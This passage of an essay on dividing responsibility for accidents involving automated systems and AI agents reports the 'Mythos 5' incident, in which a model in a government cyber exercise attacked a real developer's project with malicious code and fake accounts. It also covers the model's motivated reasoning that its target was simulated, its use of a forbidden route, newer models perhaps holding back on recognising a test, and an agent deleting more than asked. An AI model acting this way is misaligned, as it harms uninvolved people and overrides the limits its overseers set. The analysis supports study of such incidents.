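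The deleted database is a harder case because even the least-cost principle can assign responsibility to either the customer or the provider. Grigorev could have prevented this one accident in minutes. But suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 customers and each needs 5 minutes to find and turn on deletion protection, or about 8,300 hours in total. If the provider makes protection the default, it might spend 1,000 hours on the change, and customers might spend 1 minute on each of 100,000 intended deletions, for a total of about 2,700 hours. Prevention then takes less total time if the provider acts, even though the setting looks like a personal responsibility for any single customer. Railway made a change of this kind after the PocketOS deletion.

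*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic study of AI agents that act on a person's accounts, suggests assigning responsibility to whoever can best prevent, monitor or control a risk. The agent's provider would be responsible when the agent acts outside its authorised scope, and the account holder would be responsible for knowingly overriding required warnings and confirmations. Both conditions plausibly apply in the case of the deleted database, since the agent removed more than Grigorev had asked and he had switched off its permission prompts.

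The least-cost principle should determine who has to take a precaution, because it is the only one of the four that considers which precautions would have worked. The others are useful for narrower duties. A party that plans a change should announce it to those it can expect to rely on the old conditions, and a party that knows of an assumption should write it down. When an accident happens even though everyone took reasonable precautions, the company that decides how widely to use the system should usually pay.

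### What each layer owes

A specification should state its assumptions as limits that a user can compare with the planned use. A mission planner could check a map against "tolerates a drop of up to 1 km between readings" but not against "suitable for lunar terrain". No maker can list every assumption, and a list of thousands would hide the important ones, as the mass of documents did on Ariane. It is reasonable to expect the maker to list those that may become false during use and whose failure could do serious harm.

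Monitoring should cover the listed assumptions that somebody can measure, and whoever has the data should do it. The taxi company, not each car, should therefore count a city's dark traffic signals. If the maker cannot measure an assumption, it should tell the operator so in writing, because otherwise each may think the other is monitoring it.

Operational controls have to limit the damage from everything else, including assumptions that nobody listed. Suppose a web service relies on 20 assumptions, each of which fails once in ten years on average, so two fail in an average year. Its owner monitors 12 of them and catches three-quarters of their failures in time, which prevents 0.9 accidents a year and leaves 1.1. If each accident takes the service down for 24 hours, it is down for about 26 hours a year. A tested backup that restores it in one hour reduces that to 1.1 hours, even if the owner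 can't predict which assumption will fail next.

An operator that understands its environment poorly should therefore first set up backups, permissions and limits. Permissions and limits can also block useful work. For example, an agent kept out of production so that it can't delete the live database also can't repair it at night. Backups can't undo a death, so operators of a system that could kill someone have to rely more on its specification and monitoring.

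### Does sharing responsibility leave nobody answerable?

Dividing responsibility among several parties can lead each to leave the work to the others if each knows in advance what share of any loss it will pay. Suppose any one of three companies could prevent an expected loss of $100,000 by spending $40,000, and each knows it would pay a third of any loss. A company that acts alone spends $40,000 to save itself about $33,000, so none of them acts, although the three together would be $60,000 better off if one did. They could agree to split the $40,000, but only if they had identified the risk and knew of one another.

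*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake. If several parties can reduce a harm and a rule exempts one of them, that party will do too little to prevent it. In the study's example, a human supervisor is held responsible for approving an agent's last step, while the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not held responsible.

Dividing the work by task avoids both problems. If one of the three companies is specifically assigned the precaution and must pay the whole $100,000 if it fails to take it, spending $40,000 is worthwhile for that company. The others can be assigned different tasks, such as supplying data or testing backups. Before the 1999 Titan launch, nobody was specifically assigned to check the roll rate.

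An injured person shouldn't have to work out who neglected which task. Joint and several liability avoids this by letting the cyclist in the kerb example claim the whole sum from the robot's maker. The rule is less satisfactory with a threshold. If a party owes the full amount only when it is at least 51 per cent at fault, and the other party is bankrupt, then on a $100,000 loss it pays $50,000 if found 50 per cent at fault and $100,000 if found 51 per cent at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) presents mock jurors with harms involving generative AI, partly to test whether they adjust the percentages to trigger a rule like this.

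A company also cannot avoid responsibility by assigning part of it to the software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case cited in *Law at the Speed of AI*, the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument.

### Mythos 5 and the edge of the category

A model can also say something false about its environment without that falsehood causing its actions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in retrieving protected data from a simulated network. In the most serious run, the model targeted a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*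 (2026).

The episode looks at first like a system working correctly in a situation its designers had not anticipated. Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated, and a security exercise may require attacking a simulated target. The false assumption would then be that everyone the model encountered was part of the exercise.

If a false assumption causes a harm, correcting it should prevent most of that harm. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, telling agents about a change restored most of their lost success on one set of tasks. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran a comparable test for AISI. They added up to 16 statements to the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 had been relying on. These statements indicated that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers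 then let the model resume the task in a simulation that could not reach anyone.

The mistaken context does not explain Mythos 5's conduct. Even with all 16 statements in place, it prepared or attempted an attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four statements were enough for it to answer in most cases that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced the count to 3 runs in 25.

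The test has weaknesses. The corrections were in a summary, which a model may give less weight than a user's instructions, and Mythos 5 may have suspected that the replay was a simulation. But the researchers also found a bias in Mythos 5's arguments. They identified 15 kinds of invalid justification in models' answers about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. HAKUTO-R's filter also discarded correct evidence, but its rule applied equally to readings that were too high and too low. Järviniemi and colleagues call the model's pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured completing tasks, though they had no access to the training data that could confirm it.

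Mythos 5 also did not meet its specification. In its own assessment, quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", so it is not claiming that the model did what it should.

People had made mistakes too. Their instructions mistakenly forbade the intended route to the data, which made an honest solution very difficult or impossible. That may explain why the model looked for another route, but not why it ignored limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with such instructions.

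Four other incidents come closer to the category. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which people told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The testers' false assumption could have made an attack on a real system look like part of the exercise. But according to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning in one of these incidents was biased towards treating its targets as simulated, so that incident fits the category only partly at best.

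Newer Claude models attacked less in AISI's tests. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models held back because they recognised a test. If that is why they held back, a developer that accepts a model on such results is making its own environment assumption, that the model will behave the same way when it does not suspect a test.

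The duties of the three layers still apply when a model departs from its specification. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Restricting it was probably the easiest precaution available, and would have protected the maintainer whether the model was mistaken about its target or disregarded the evidence.
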